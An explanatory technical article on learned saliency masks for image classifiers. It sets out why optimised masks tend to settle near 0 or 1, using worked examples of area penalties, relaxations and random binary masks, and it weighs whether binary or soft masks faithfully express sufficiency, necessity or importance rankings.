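# Why learned saliency masks settle near zero or one, and whether binary or soft masks are more faithful

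## What is a learned saliency mask, and what would make it faithful?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "street sign". A saliency map is a picture of the same size as the image that marks the parts a score depends on. A learned saliency mask is a saliency map found by optimisation. A computer covers parts of the image, measures how the score changes, and adjusts the cover until a small part of the image accounts for the score.

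A learned saliency mask assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, and a value of 0 replaces it with a fill such as grey or blur. A binary mask contains only 0s and 1s, while a soft mask can also contain values in between. Most methods search for a soft mask, but the result is often nearly binary, as *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) reports of its own masks. Whether a nearly binary mask represents the classifier more faithfully, or is only easier to look at, depends on what a mask value means and what would make a mask correct.

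### The blend and the two objectives

Call the image x, the mask m and the fill a. At every pixel the classifier receives

masked image = m · x + (1 − m) · a

A reddish pixel might have red, green and blue values of 200, 60 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the fill might be a mid-grey of 128 in each channel. The pixel stays the same when m = 1 and turns grey when m = 0. When m = 0.4, the red channel becomes 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 128 = 156.8, and the green and blue channels become 100.8 and 92.8. The classifier then receives a dull brownish pink that matches neither the original pixel nor the fill.

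The method goes back to Fong and Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), which tried a constant colour, random noise and blur as fills. Its blur departs slightly from the formula, because the mask value sets how strongly the image is blurred at each pixel instead of mixing a sharp image with a blurred one. Later papers use more elaborate fills. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative model to fill the masked regions with plausible content, and Trędowicz and colleagues combine a blurred copy of the image with a heavily distorted one.

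Write f for the classifier's score for the class of interest. The preservation objective looks for the smallest region that keeps this score high:

minimise −f(m · x + (1 − m) · a) + λ₁ · Σ m + λ₂ · TV(m)

The deletion objective looks for the smallest region whose removal brings the score down:

minimise f(m · x + (1 − m) · a) + λ₁ · Σ (1 − m) + λ₂ · TV(m)

The sums over all pixels are the area penalty, or L1 term, which increases with every pixel kept in the first case and every pixel removed in the second. TV stands for total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, with each difference raised to an exponent that varies between papers. Fong and Vedaldi added it because the search otherwise tends to find mask artefacts, which are finely patterned masks that mislead the classifier by their own shape.

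The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the trade-off between score, area and smoothness. A pixel is worth keeping only if it raises the score enough to outweigh the area penalty it adds. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, later criticised this weighting because the three terms have no common unit, and different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. The "smallest region" is therefore the smallest only for a given choice of weights.

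### One image at a time, or a trained masker

Fong and Vedaldi ran a new optimisation for every image. They started with a small circular mask in the centre and improved it over 300 steps of gradient descent. The mask was a coarse 28 × 28 grid of values that they enlarged to the size of the image. Each mask is specific to one image and one class. This approach is still in use, and Trędowicz and colleagues run 2,000 steps per image.

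In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) proposed training a second neural network, a masker, that takes any image and a class and outputs a mask in one pass. They trained it on 250,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Their objective combines preservation, which rewards a high score when the classifier sees only the marked region, with deletion, which penalises a high score when that region is removed. Two more terms encourage smooth masks and penalise their area. A masker trained only with correct classes learned to ignore the class and outline the dominant object, so in 30% of cases they supplied a false class and applied the area penalty alone. The trained masker processed more than a hundred images per second.

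Dabkowski and Gal also thought a trained masker produced better masks. They argued that a mask optimised for a single image overfits to it and needs so much smoothing that it turns out blurry. A masker has to find patterns that work across many images, which makes artefacts harder to learn, though they conceded that it could still learn them in theory. A trained masker is fast because it runs without the classifier, so its mask for a new image is only a prediction of what would preserve or destroy the classifier's score. That prediction may be wrong, and the only way to check is to run the masked image through the classifier.

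### Why the masks are soft

Both objectives concern a region, which is a set of pixels and therefore a binary mask. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a framework covering 26 explanation methods, accordingly restates both mask methods as problems of choosing a subset. Solving such a problem exactly means examining every subset, and d pixels have 2^d of them. For a 224 × 224 image, that number has about 15,000 digits. Even the 28 × 28 grid allows roughly 10^236 binary masks. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) notes that the problem is NP-hard for classifiers in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always solves it.

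A relaxation avoids this problem by letting each mask value range from 0 to 1 and replacing the count of kept pixels with the sum of the mask values. Unlike a binary mask, a relaxed mask can change by small amounts. If one mask value rises slightly, its pixel changes by that increase times x − a, and the classifier's derivatives give the effect on the score. A single backward pass through the network computes these effects for all the mask values at once, which determines the direction in which to adjust each one.

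In their 2019 paper, Fong and colleagues first define the mask with values of 0 or 1, then relax it so they can use gradients. Trędowicz and colleagues likewise chose a soft mask to avoid a combinatorial search. Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 paper is less explicit, because it uses a soft mask from the outset. Covert and colleagues described that mask as the relaxation of a subset problem, which fits well with the 2017 paper's emphasis on deleting regions.

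Values between zero and one were thus introduced to make the search easier. They have no meaning in the question about subsets, because a pixel cannot be 0.4 in a set. Researchers have since given them at least three meanings.

### Three readings of 0.4

Taken literally, a mask value sets how much a pixel is faded. Fong and colleagues describe the mask as controlling the strength of the perturbation at each pixel. If the maximum blur has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, a mask value of 0.4 means a blur of 6. On this reading, the mask describes one altered image, in which some pixels are partly faded, and the claim is that the classifier gives that image a certain score.

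A mask value can also be the probability that a pixel is kept. Chang and colleagues draw many random binary masks from these probabilities and optimise the probabilities, which then form the saliency map. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) describes the same method, which it uses to judge the explanation on binary masks. A pixel with a value of 0.4 is intact in 40% of the draws and fully replaced in the other 60%. The saliency map is then a claim about the average score over those draws, and ideally no image given to the classifier contains a half-faded pixel.

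Most people probably read a value of 0.4 in a saliency map as a degree of importance, more than 0.3 and less than 0.7. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) also treat the mask as a heat map when they evaluate it. They keep the highest-ranked pixels and grey out the rest, so only the order of the values matters.

These are different claims, as a simple example shows. Suppose the score depends on a single patch, which has a mask value of 0.4, and is 1 when the patch is at least 30% visible and 0 otherwise. If the mask value is how visible the patch is, the score is 1. If it is the probability of keeping the patch, the average score is 0.4. If it is a degree of importance, it predicts neither number. The first two readings agree if the score rises linearly with the mask values, but there is no reason to expect that of a neural network.

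Two masks can rank the pixels identically and still produce different faded images and survival rates. For example, squaring every value in a mask turns 0.7 into 0.49 and 0.4 into 0.16 but leaves the order of the pixels unchanged. Reading an optimised mask as a ranking also has a problem, because the objectives above score the mask as a whole, and no term in them requires a pixel at 0.7 to matter more to the classifier than a pixel at 0.4.

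Most of the ambiguity disappears when mask values are 0 or 1. A pixel with a value of 1 is fully visible, certain to survive, and in the more important group. This clarity is an advantage of binary masks, but a clear claim about the classifier can still be false.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly reports what the classifier's output depends on. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this definition is incomplete, because the form of an explanation does not settle what it claims. Someone given a set of features may conclude that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. Someone given a list of scores may use it to rank the features, or to predict how much the output will change when the features do. Shanklin and colleagues show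 that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. So it makes little sense to ask whether a mask is faithful before choosing the claim to test. Three claims matter most for masks.

Sufficiency means that the marked region alone supports the prediction. The test is to keep the region, replace everything else and compare scores:

sufficiency gap = f(whole image) − f(region kept, rest replaced)

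A small gap is good. Necessity means that the prediction fails without the region:

necessity drop = f(whole image) − f(region replaced, rest kept)

Here a large drop is good. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* defines necessity more exactly: removing the region must bring the output close to what the classifier gives when no part of the image is available. A region can be necessary in this sense even if a single pixel inside it is not. The entire image passes both tests trivially, so the objectives need an area penalty.

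Sufficient and necessary regions can differ a lot when the evidence is redundant. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* tests a network trained to detect brain haemorrhages on scans that contain several. The sufficient masks marked one or two of the haemorrhages, never all, because one or two were enough for the prediction. The necessary masks covered at least part of every haemorrhage, because any left visible could be enough to preserve the prediction. Both kinds of mask are correct, but a doctor would be wrong to read the sufficient mask as a complete list of what the network had reacted to.

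Both claims also depend on the fill. A region may be sufficient against a blurred background but not against a grey one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more generally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions have meaning only relative to such choices, and that authors should report them.

The third claim is that the ranking is correct. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) defines a ranking as faithful if it places feature j above feature k whenever j is more important to the model. This requires a measure of importance. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), which tests explanations given by language models, found that ranking features by how likely they are to change a decision when altered does not always give the same order as ranking them by how likely they are to preserve it when retained. Even when the two orders are broadly similar, a claim that one feature is more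 important than another needs to state which criterion it uses.

A binary mask can fully express sufficiency and necessity, because both are claims about a set of pixels and the mask specifies that set. For a given fill, anyone with access to the classifier can check these claims. If the score stays high under a soft mask, that shows that a partly faded image suffices. To conclude that certain pixels suffice, someone must first choose a cut-off to make the mask binary, and the classifier may respond differently to the resulting image.

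Ranking pixels by importance requires graded values. A binary mask sorts pixels into two groups and leaves ties within each, so by the formal definition it fails as a ranking if two kept pixels differ in importance. It also cannot predict how much the score would change if a given pixel changed. A series of binary masks recovers some of this information. Fong and colleagues computed nearly binary masks for fixed areas from 5% to 80% of the image, and treated the order in which regions appeared as their order of importance. But they optimised each mask separately, so a pixel in the 5% mask may not be in the 10% mask.

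## How close to zero and one do trained masks come?

The difference between soft and binary masks matters in practice only if trained masks contain a fair number of middle values. Phang, Park and Geras (2020) provide the most direct evidence in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. They trained a series of maskers on ImageNet and plotted how often each mask value occurred. Most of the distributions were highly bimodal, with most values close to 0 or 1.

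### Maskers trained on ImageNet

The masker in these experiments is a two-layer convolutional network. It takes as input the internal activations of a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and ends in a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Phang and colleagues compared the preservation objective, the deletion objective and a variant of deletion that rewards uncertainty about the rest of the image, measured by the entropy of the classifier's class probabilities.

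They added an area penalty and a total variation (TV) penalty with squared differences. The area penalty applied only to images whose mask already met its goal, for instance because the classifier still recognised the object in the kept region.

The experiments tested the objectives in two settings. In the fixed setting, the classifier never changes. In the continually trained setting, the classifier keeps learning from masked images while the masker trains, and the masker has to work against a pool of the classifier's past versions.

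For each model, they pooled the mask values from 50,000 held-out images and sorted them into ten buckets. They published the results as bar charts but gave no figure for the share of middle values, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. They chose each model by searching over penalty weights and learning rates for the masks that best located objects. A mask that separates an object cleanly from its background does well on that test, so the search may have favoured bimodal masks.

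In *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), whose continual training Phang and colleagues adopted, report a mask entropy of 0.21 with a fixed classifier and 0.05 with a continually trained one. They give no formula. If this is the usual binary entropy, −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m), averaged over pixels, it ranges from 0 for a binary mask to 0.69 for a mask that is 0.5 everywhere. An average of 0.21 could then mean that every value is about 0.05 away from 0 or 1, or that 30% of the pixels are at 0.5 and the rest are exactly 0 or 1. For an average of 0.05, the corresponding figures are about 0.01 and 7%.

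Even the fixed classifier gave fairly polarised masks, and continual training polarised them further. Żołna and colleagues used an area penalty but no TV penalty, so the tendency does not depend on TV.

Continual training probably has this effect because the classifier learns to use whatever the mask leaves behind. A pixel faded to 0.4 may confuse a classifier that was not trained on faded pixels, but one that was can still use it as evidence, so the masker has to remove it completely. However, Phang and colleagues point out that masks from this setting show what any classifier of the kind could use, and may be inadequate for explaining one specific classifier. The more binary masks in this comparison are therefore less suitable for judging faithfulness to a given network.

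### Nearly binary masks without a binarising step

Trędowicz and colleagues use neither a masker nor a TV penalty. Their method, SEAMS, assigns each pixel an unrestricted number ℓ and computes the mask in two steps:

u = softplus(ℓ) = ln(1 + e^ℓ)

m = clip(α · u / mean(u), 0, 1)

The softplus makes every number positive, the division scales the numbers so that their average is α, and the clip sets anything above 1 to 1. A pixel can therefore reach exactly 1 but can only approach 0. The budget α limits how much of the image can stay visible. The optimiser learns α along with the mask, starting from 0.25, and a penalty of 2α pushes α down, taking the place of the area penalty.

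Trędowicz and colleagues report that the final masks have only a narrow transition region between kept and replaced pixels. They attribute this to the normalisation, which fixes the mask's average for a given budget, so that values in one region can rise only if others fall, and the regions that gain end at 1 while the rest fall towards 0.

That explanation is incomplete. In an image of four pixels with a budget of 0.25, the masks (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) both have the required average. SEAMS starts from the uniform mask, since every ℓ is initially 0. The normalisation alone would leave that mask unchanged, so something else must drive its values towards zero and one.

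The classifier's output determines which mask values rise. Let g be how much the match with the original output improves per unit of extra visibility at a given pixel. Differentiating through the normalisation shows that a gradient step raises u at that pixel only if its g exceeds the u-weighted average of g over all pixels. If every pixel had the same g, the mask would stay uniform. If some pixels keep an above-average g however visible they become, their u rises until it reaches the clip. Above the clip, a higher u adds no visibility, so g counts as zero there and the same comparison brings u back down.

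But g can also fall as a pixel becomes more visible. If a patch has its full effect once it is 30% visible, as in the earlier example, raising its mask value above 0.3 gains nothing, and the budget is better used elsewhere or reduced. The normalisation makes pixels compete, but whether their mask values end up at 0 and 1 depends on how the classifier responds to partly faded pixels.

It is also hard to judge how close the masks are to binary, because neither the paper nor its appendix gives a distribution of mask values. The pictures are a poor substitute because, for their extended comparison, Trędowicz and colleagues clipped the highest values and then stretched the maps to the full brightness range, which makes any mask look closer to binary.

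Their stability checks offer an indirect test, though. They repeated each optimisation from five random seeds and compared the masks by the cosine similarity of the raw values and by the overlap of the regions above 0.5 (the shared area divided by the area that at least one region covers). For two exactly binary masks, the cosine similarity cannot exceed the square root of the overlap, and it reaches that limit when one region lies inside the other. The limit also holds for averages over many pairs.

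When the target was the class probability of a small vision transformer, the average overlap was 0.617, which gives a limit of 0.785, but the reported cosine similarity was 0.846. The reported similarity exceeds the limit for all six combinations of two classifiers and three targets, so the masks contain enough middle values to affect the comparison.

This is compatible with a narrow transition region. The kept regions are small, so a mask can look almost binary even when a large part of its kept region is in the transition. For the same classifier and target, the budget ended at an average of 0.017 over ten images, which is about 850 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. If those pixels formed a disc, a border three pixels wide would contain roughly 310 pixels, more than a third of the disc's area.

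### Masks that stay soft

Other optimisations leave more mask values between zero and one. One example is the blurry single-image masks that Dabkowski and Gal criticised. Their evidence is a handful of pictures, and they were arguing for their own trained masker, but a strong smoothness penalty could plausibly produce soft masks.

*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022), which optimises a whole path of masks from the original image to the fill, states that masks typically take values between zero and one. Its algorithm therefore interrupts gradient descent with a step that moves values below one half slightly towards 0 and values above one half slightly towards 1, which would be unnecessary if the masks reached these extremes by themselves.

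Two recent methods also penalise intermediate mask values. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train a new masker for every image and add a penalty on m − m², which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, to avoid "fuzzy heatmaps". *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) uses the same penalty for the same reason. The use of this penalty is weak evidence that the masks would otherwise be soft. Suhail and colleagues also apply a hard threshold, and their discussion of the loss terms concentrates on area and total variation, so it does not show what the masks would look like with neither the penalty nor the threshold.

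Middle values can also be useful to the masker. In *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019), the mask value is the probability of keeping a pixel. A low probability across a region removes most of its pixels, but the scattered pixels that remain can still give the classifier enough information, much as a photograph remains recognisable at low resolution. If a thin sample of a whole object informs the classifier better than one intact part with the same number of pixels, the best mask has middle values, since an area penalty is the same for both.

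### The limits of a pooled histogram

A histogram of mask values pooled over many images can be bimodal even if no individual mask marks a region. For example, a masker that kept half of the images whole and erased the other half would produce only values of 0 and 1.

Training can produce degenerate maskers. In a later experiment, Phang and colleagues gave the masker only the earliest of five layers of the classifier. With a fixed classifier, the average mask value was 0.84, and a box around the masked region missed the labelled object in 48.2% of images, hardly better than the 50.9% from keeping the entire image. With continual training, the average mask value was 0.008. An average that low means that at least 92% of the values fall below 0.1, in the lowest of ten buckets, whatever the masks look like.

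The better maskers pass this check. When the objective covered both the kept region and the rest, the masks averaged 0.36 for the fixed classifier and 0.47 for the continually trained one, and the boxes missed in 35.7% and 33.4% of images. A masker that kept or erased whole images would have missed in at least 50.9%. When the objective covered only the removed region, the fixed classifier's maskers located objects very poorly, so the check can't rule out that they kept or erased whole images.

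Żołna and colleagues tuned the area penalty so that the masks marked about half of each image. The marked share had a standard deviation across images of 0.14 with the fixed classifier and 0.19 with the continually trained one. It would have been 0.5 if the masks had kept half of the images whole and erased the rest, so most of the polarisation must lie within individual masks.

Middle values at the borders of regions are also easy to miss in a pooled histogram. The 310 border pixels in the example above make up 0.6% of the image. Spread over eight middle buckets, they would be invisible next to the background bar, which holds more than 95% of the pixels. Yet these are the pixels whose place in the explanation depends on the choice of cut-off.

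Some of these border values come from enlarging the mask rather than from the optimisation. Dabkowski and Gal's model produces a mask at a quarter of the image's width and height and enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which turns a sharp step from 0 to 1 into a ramp about four pixels wide. Żołna and colleagues enlarge a 56 × 56 mask by the same factor but copy the nearest value, which creates no new intermediate values. Two masks that are equally polarised before enlargement can therefore have different histograms at full size.

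Wide buckets can also hide differences between mask values near zero. A ten-bucket chart puts 0.001 and 0.09 in the same bucket, although a mask value of 0.09 still lets 9% of the original pixel through.

A more informative measure would ignore the empty background, such as the sum of m − m² over an image divided by the sum of m. For example, three masks could each average 0.017, with 1.7% of pixels at 1 in the first, 3.4% at 0.5 in the second, 17% at 0.1 in the third, and zeros everywhere else. A pooled histogram would show a tall bar near 0 for all three, but the ratios would be 0, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively.

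## Why does a penalty on area push pixels to the extremes?

The area penalty is linear, so raising a mask value by 0.1 increases the penalty by the same amount whether the value was 0 or 0.9. If the classifier's score is also linear in the mask values, the loss for each pixel is a straight line, with its lowest point at 0 or 1. Mask values go to the extremes because of the linear penalty, a nearly linear score and the limits at 0 and 1 together, not because of the penalty alone. For some nonlinear classifier responses, the best value is in between.

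### The linear case

Suppose the score is a constant plus Σ g_i · m_i, where g_i is what pixel i contributes when it is fully visible. A linear classifier with weight w_i on pixel i has g_i = w_i · (x_i − a_i), which reduces to the w_i · x_i that Fong and Vedaldi derive for a fill of zero. A pixel that happens to match the fill contributes nothing, however large its weight. Without the TV term, the preservation objective becomes

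minimise Σ (λ − g_i) · m_i, with every m_i between 0 and 1

No term involves two pixels, so each m_i can be optimized separately. If g_i is larger than λ, the bracket is negative, so increasing m_i lowers the loss until m_i reaches 1. If g_i is smaller than λ, m_i goes to 0. If the two are equal, m_i does not affect the loss.

If four pixels have g = (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.05) and λ = 0.4, the brackets are −0.5, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.35, so the best mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). The second pixel's g exceeds λ by only 0.1, but its mask value is 1, the same as the first pixel's.

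A squared penalty produces a soft mask instead. If the penalty on each pixel is m²/2 rather than λ · m, the pixel's loss is m²/2 − g · m, which has slope m − g and is lowest at m = g. The mask is then (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.05). The penalty grows slowly near m = 0 and faster as m increases, so every pixel ends up partly visible. For this linear classifier, the squared-penalty mask matches the contributions exactly, while the L1 mask shows only which of them exceed 0.4.

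The L1 penalty pushes pixels only towards 0, and the classifier's score pushes them towards 1. The penalty alone would give the mask (0, 0, 0, 0), while the score alone would give (1, 1, 1, 1), because all four contributions are positive. Both masks are binary but useless. Phang and colleagues warn that, without regularisation, trained maskers may also keep or remove the entire image. The weight λ determines which pixels go to which end. Any λ between 0.3 and 0.5 gives the same mask here, but just above 0.5 the second pixel drops straight from 1 to 0.

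The penalty also pushes pixels to the extremes when the masker is uncertain. Suppose a masker cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of image, and a certain pixel contributes 0.9 in one kind and 0.1 in the other. The average contribution is 0.5, which is above λ = 0.4, so the masker's best output is 1 for both kinds, even though the correct value for the second kind is 0.

### Corners and bang-bang control

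A fixed budget produces the same kind of mask as a penalty. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) limits the sum of the mask values to a whole number k. For a linear score, the best mask keeps the k pixels with the largest contributions, leaving out any that are negative. With k = 2, the best mask for the four pixels is again (1, 1, 0, 0).

This is a linear programme, meaning that the objective and the limits are both linear. If the permitted region is bounded, there is always an optimal solution at one of its corners, and here every corner is a binary mask. If the budget were 1.5, a corner could have one fractional value, and the best mask would be (1, 0.5, 0, 0).

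Control theorists call solutions of this kind bang-bang. For example, the quickest way to boil water is to use full heat until it boils and then switch the heat off. *Stability of optimal shapes and convergence of thresholding algorithms* (2023) defines a bang-bang function as one that equals 1 on a region of prescribed volume and 0 elsewhere, which is a binary mask with a fixed area.

*Analysis of a toy model for optimal crop protection* (2024) gives a short proof that these functions are the corners. If a function takes middle values over some region, one can raise it slightly in one part of the region and lower it by the same total in another, or do the reverse. The original function is the average of the two results, so it is not a corner. A linear objective's value at the original function is likewise the average of its values at the two results, so at least one of the changes does not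 make the objective worse.

### When the score curves

A neural network's score is not linear in the mask, so the contribution g_i is now a slope, the rate at which the score rises per unit of extra visibility at pixel i, given the current mask. At an optimum, this slope is at least λ for a pixel at 1, at most λ for a pixel at 0, and exactly λ for a pixel in between.

A linear score would have a slope of exactly λ only by coincidence. But the slope of a curved score can fall to λ as the pixel becomes more visible, and the mask value then stops rising.

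This is another reason not to read a soft mask as a ranking. Without a TV term, two pixels with values of 0.7 and 0.4 in a fully optimised mask have the same slope, λ. Their values show only how far each had to rise before its slope fell to λ.

Suppose the score from one pixel is 2m − m², which rises quickly at first and levels off at m = 1. With λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.4m − (2m − m²), which is lowest at m = 0.8. Raising m from 0.8 to 1 would add 0.04 to the score but 0.08 to the penalty, so the pixel stays partly faded.

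A convex response, which rises slowly at first and then faster, has the opposite effect. If the score is m², the loss is 0 at m = 0, rises to a peak at m = 0.2, and falls to −0.6 at m = 1. Gradient descent therefore moves the mask value to 0 or 1, depending on where it starts. A value that starts at 0.1 goes to 0, even though the loss is much lower at 1.

*Optimal location of resources maximizing the total population size in logistic models* (2019) uses this property of convex functions to show that the best distribution of resources is bang-bang, meaning that every location gets either the minimum or the maximum. *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker condition, that the loss is concave in each variable while the others stay fixed. For a preservation mask, this means the score must be linear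 or convex in each mask value, but need not be convex in all of them jointly. The paper's procedure rounds one value at a time to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the lower loss, and no step increases the loss.

The deletion objective reverses these results because the score enters the loss with the opposite sign. For the response 2m − m², the deletion loss is 2m − m² + 0.4 · (1 − m), which is 0.4 at m = 0, 1.04 at m = 0.8 and 1 at m = 1, so the best value is 0 instead of 0.8. For the response m², the best value is 0.2. The same evidence in the same classifier can therefore produce a faded pixel under one objective and a binary one under the other.

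With the levelling response, a deletion mask that starts at 1 stays there, because removing a little of the pixel hardly changes the score but adds the full penalty. Fong and Vedaldi partly avoid this by starting with the smallest central disc mask that suppresses the score almost as much as blurring the whole image does.

### The choice of score

The curvature of the score depends on which output the method uses. Fong and Vedaldi use the softmax probability, which cannot exceed 1, so it must level off. Chang and colleagues use the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit.

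If a two-class classifier has log-odds of 6m − 3 when one patch has mask value m, its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.95 as m goes from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.4 and a start at m = 0.5, a preservation mask that uses the probability as its score settles at about 0.93. If the log-odds are 20m − 10, the classifier changes more abruptly but the mask is softer. It settles at about 0.69, because the classifier is already 98% certain there and raising m further would add less to the probability than to the penalty. With the log-odds as the score, the slope is 6 or 20 throughout, far above λ, and both masks go to 1.

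Some methods make the loss curved even for a linear classifier. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) penalises half the squared difference between the original and masked scores, plus λ times the sum of the mask values. For the four pixels above, let G be the amount of score that the mask loses. Making pixel i more visible then reduces the squared term at the rate g_i · G, so the bracket λ − g_i becomes λ − g_i · G.

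The best mask is now (1, 0.1, 0, 0). Its shortfall is 0.8, so the second pixel's slope is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which equals λ. Only one pixel has a value between 0 and 1 because the loss is nonlinear only in the total shortfall, and adjusting one pixel is enough to bring that shortfall to the level where the pixel's slope equals λ.

The noise fill in the 2019 method can produce many more middle values. The method averages the squared difference over random fills, so the loss includes both the output's variance and the error in its mean. In a linear classifier with independent noise at each pixel, a pixel contributes variance in proportion to (1 − m)². Showing half of the pixel removes three quarters of that variance for half the area penalty, which favors partial visibility at every noisy pixel. If the noise contributes (1 − m)²/2 to the loss and λ = 0.4, the mask value of a pixel with no other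 effect settles at 0.6.

The same difficulty occurs outside image saliency. *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (2025) uses masks to choose which weights to remove from a language model. It also minimizes a squared error and lets mask values range from 0 to 1. The solution may not be binary, so the method sets the k largest values to 1 and the rest to 0, and the paper bounds how much this rounding can increase the error.

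A soft mask can arise from binary ones, as in the Frank-Wolfe algorithm used in the 2021 paper by Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta. At each step, the algorithm replaces the curved loss with a straight-line approximation. The best mask for that approximation is binary, and the algorithm moves the current mask part of the way towards it. The result approaches a binary mask if every step picks the same one, but is a blend with middle values if the steps keep picking different ones.

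### Redundant evidence

Two pixels can also carry the same evidence. Suppose the score is min(1, m₁ + m₂), so one fully visible pixel or two half-faded ones give the full score of 1. With λ = 0.4, the masks (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have a penalty of 0.4 and a loss of −0.6, as does every other mask whose values add up to 1. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* notes more generally that its relaxed problem may not have a unique solution.

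Gradient descent does not break this tie. Until the score reaches 1, the slope is the same for both pixels, so their values rise at the same rate and the difference between them stays constant. From (0, 0), descent ends at (0.5, 0.5), and from (0.2, 0.1) it ends at (0.55, 0.45). Any difference between the final values comes from the starting mask, because the classifier's score depends equally on both pixels.

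The tie disappears if a faded pixel keeps a disproportionate share of its evidence. Suppose the score is min(1, √m₁ + √m₂), so that a pixel at 25% visibility provides half of the evidence. The mask (0.25, 0.25) then scores 1, the same as (1, 0), with half the area, so its loss is lower (−0.8 rather than −0.6). The soft mask is the correct answer to the relaxed problem, but it would mislead anyone looking for the smallest set of pixels, because it includes two pixels when one is enough.

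For the original response, min(1, m₁ + m₂), deletion has no such tie. Removing both pixels gives a loss of 0.8, keeping both gives 1, and removing only one gives 1.4, because the penalty rises while the score stays at 1. The best deletion mask is (0, 0), but gradient descent starting from (1, 1) will not find it, because removing a little of either pixel does not change the score.

### Random binary masks

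The picture is simpler if a mask value is the probability of keeping a pixel, because the classifier then receives only binary masks. Let p_i be the probability for pixel i, and let z be a mask in which the method draws each pixel independently. Write f(z) for the score under that mask. The loss is

L(p) = λ · Σ p_i − E[f(z)]

where E stands for the average over draws. Now hold all the probabilities except one fixed. Let A be the average score when pixel i is present and B the average score when it is absent. Neither depends on p_i, because the draws at the other pixels are independent of it. So

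E[f(z)] = p_i · A + (1 − p_i) · B

and the loss changes at the constant rate λ − (A − B) as p_i increases. It is linear in each probability, however complicated the classifier is. The difference A − B takes the place of g_i.

To see that some optimum is a corner, we can start from any optimal set of probabilities. Because the loss is a straight line in p₁, we can move p₁ to either 0 or 1 without raising the loss. We can then do the same for p₂, using the new p₁, and continue through all the pixels. Every probability is then 0 or 1, and the loss is no higher than at the start.

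A lemma in *Smoothing Binary Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that relaxing a binary problem in this way leaves its minimum unchanged. The average score is called the multilinear extension of f. The survey *Submodular Functions* (2009) defines it as the only function that is linear in each variable separately and agrees with f on every binary mask.

In the example with two redundant pixels, probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) leave both pixels missing in a quarter of the draws, so the average score is 0.75 and the loss is 0.4 − 0.75 = −0.35. At (1, 0), the score is always 1 and the loss is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Random drawing therefore breaks the tie in favour of the binary mask, because that mask always keeps one of the two pixels.

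Sampling also leaves out the classifier's response to faded pixels. *Concave Roofs and Downward Recovery for DR-Submodular Polynomial Maximization* (2026) describes how the conversion works for polynomials, where it replaces every power of a variable with the variable itself. The response 2m − m² becomes 2m − m = m, and the optimum for λ = 0.4 moves from 0.8 to 1.

This result qualifies the earlier point about a thin sample of pixels spread over a whole object. If pixels are drawn independently and the penalty is linear, some binary mask does at least as well as a soft mask of low probabilities, because the average over random draws cannot beat the best single draw. But that binary mask may be a fine pattern of isolated pixels that a masker cannot produce or a smoothness penalty rules out.

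### Why descent can miss the corner

The proof shows that a binary optimum exists, but gradient descent may not reach it. With the redundant pixels, the slope of the loss for p₁ is λ − (1 − p₂). At (0.5, 0.5), the slope is −0.1 for both pixels, so both probabilities rise together until they reach (0.6, 0.6), where both slopes are zero. The loss there is −0.36, well above the optimum of −0.6. Exact descent from an equal start keeps the two probabilities equal, but any small difference between them would grow and lead to a corner.

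Chang and colleagues start every probability at 0.5, but they estimate the slopes from random batches of masks. This noise would probably break any symmetry at the starting point.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trap in the max-cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest total weight. If every variable is at 0.5, all the slopes are zero. A penalty on fractional values does not help, because it is also flat at 0.5. Their algorithm therefore nudges values that stall near 0.5.

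A coarse mask can turn this trap into the true optimum. Suppose both redundant pixels share one probability p, but the method still draws them separately. The loss is then 0.8p − (2p − p²), which is lowest at p = 0.6. The proof no longer applies because it requires a separate probability for every independent draw. This could matter for Chang and colleagues, who optimise a 56 × 56 grid of probabilities and enlarge it to 224 × 224. If a single coin flip decided both redundant pixels, the loss would again be linear in p and the optimum would be 1.

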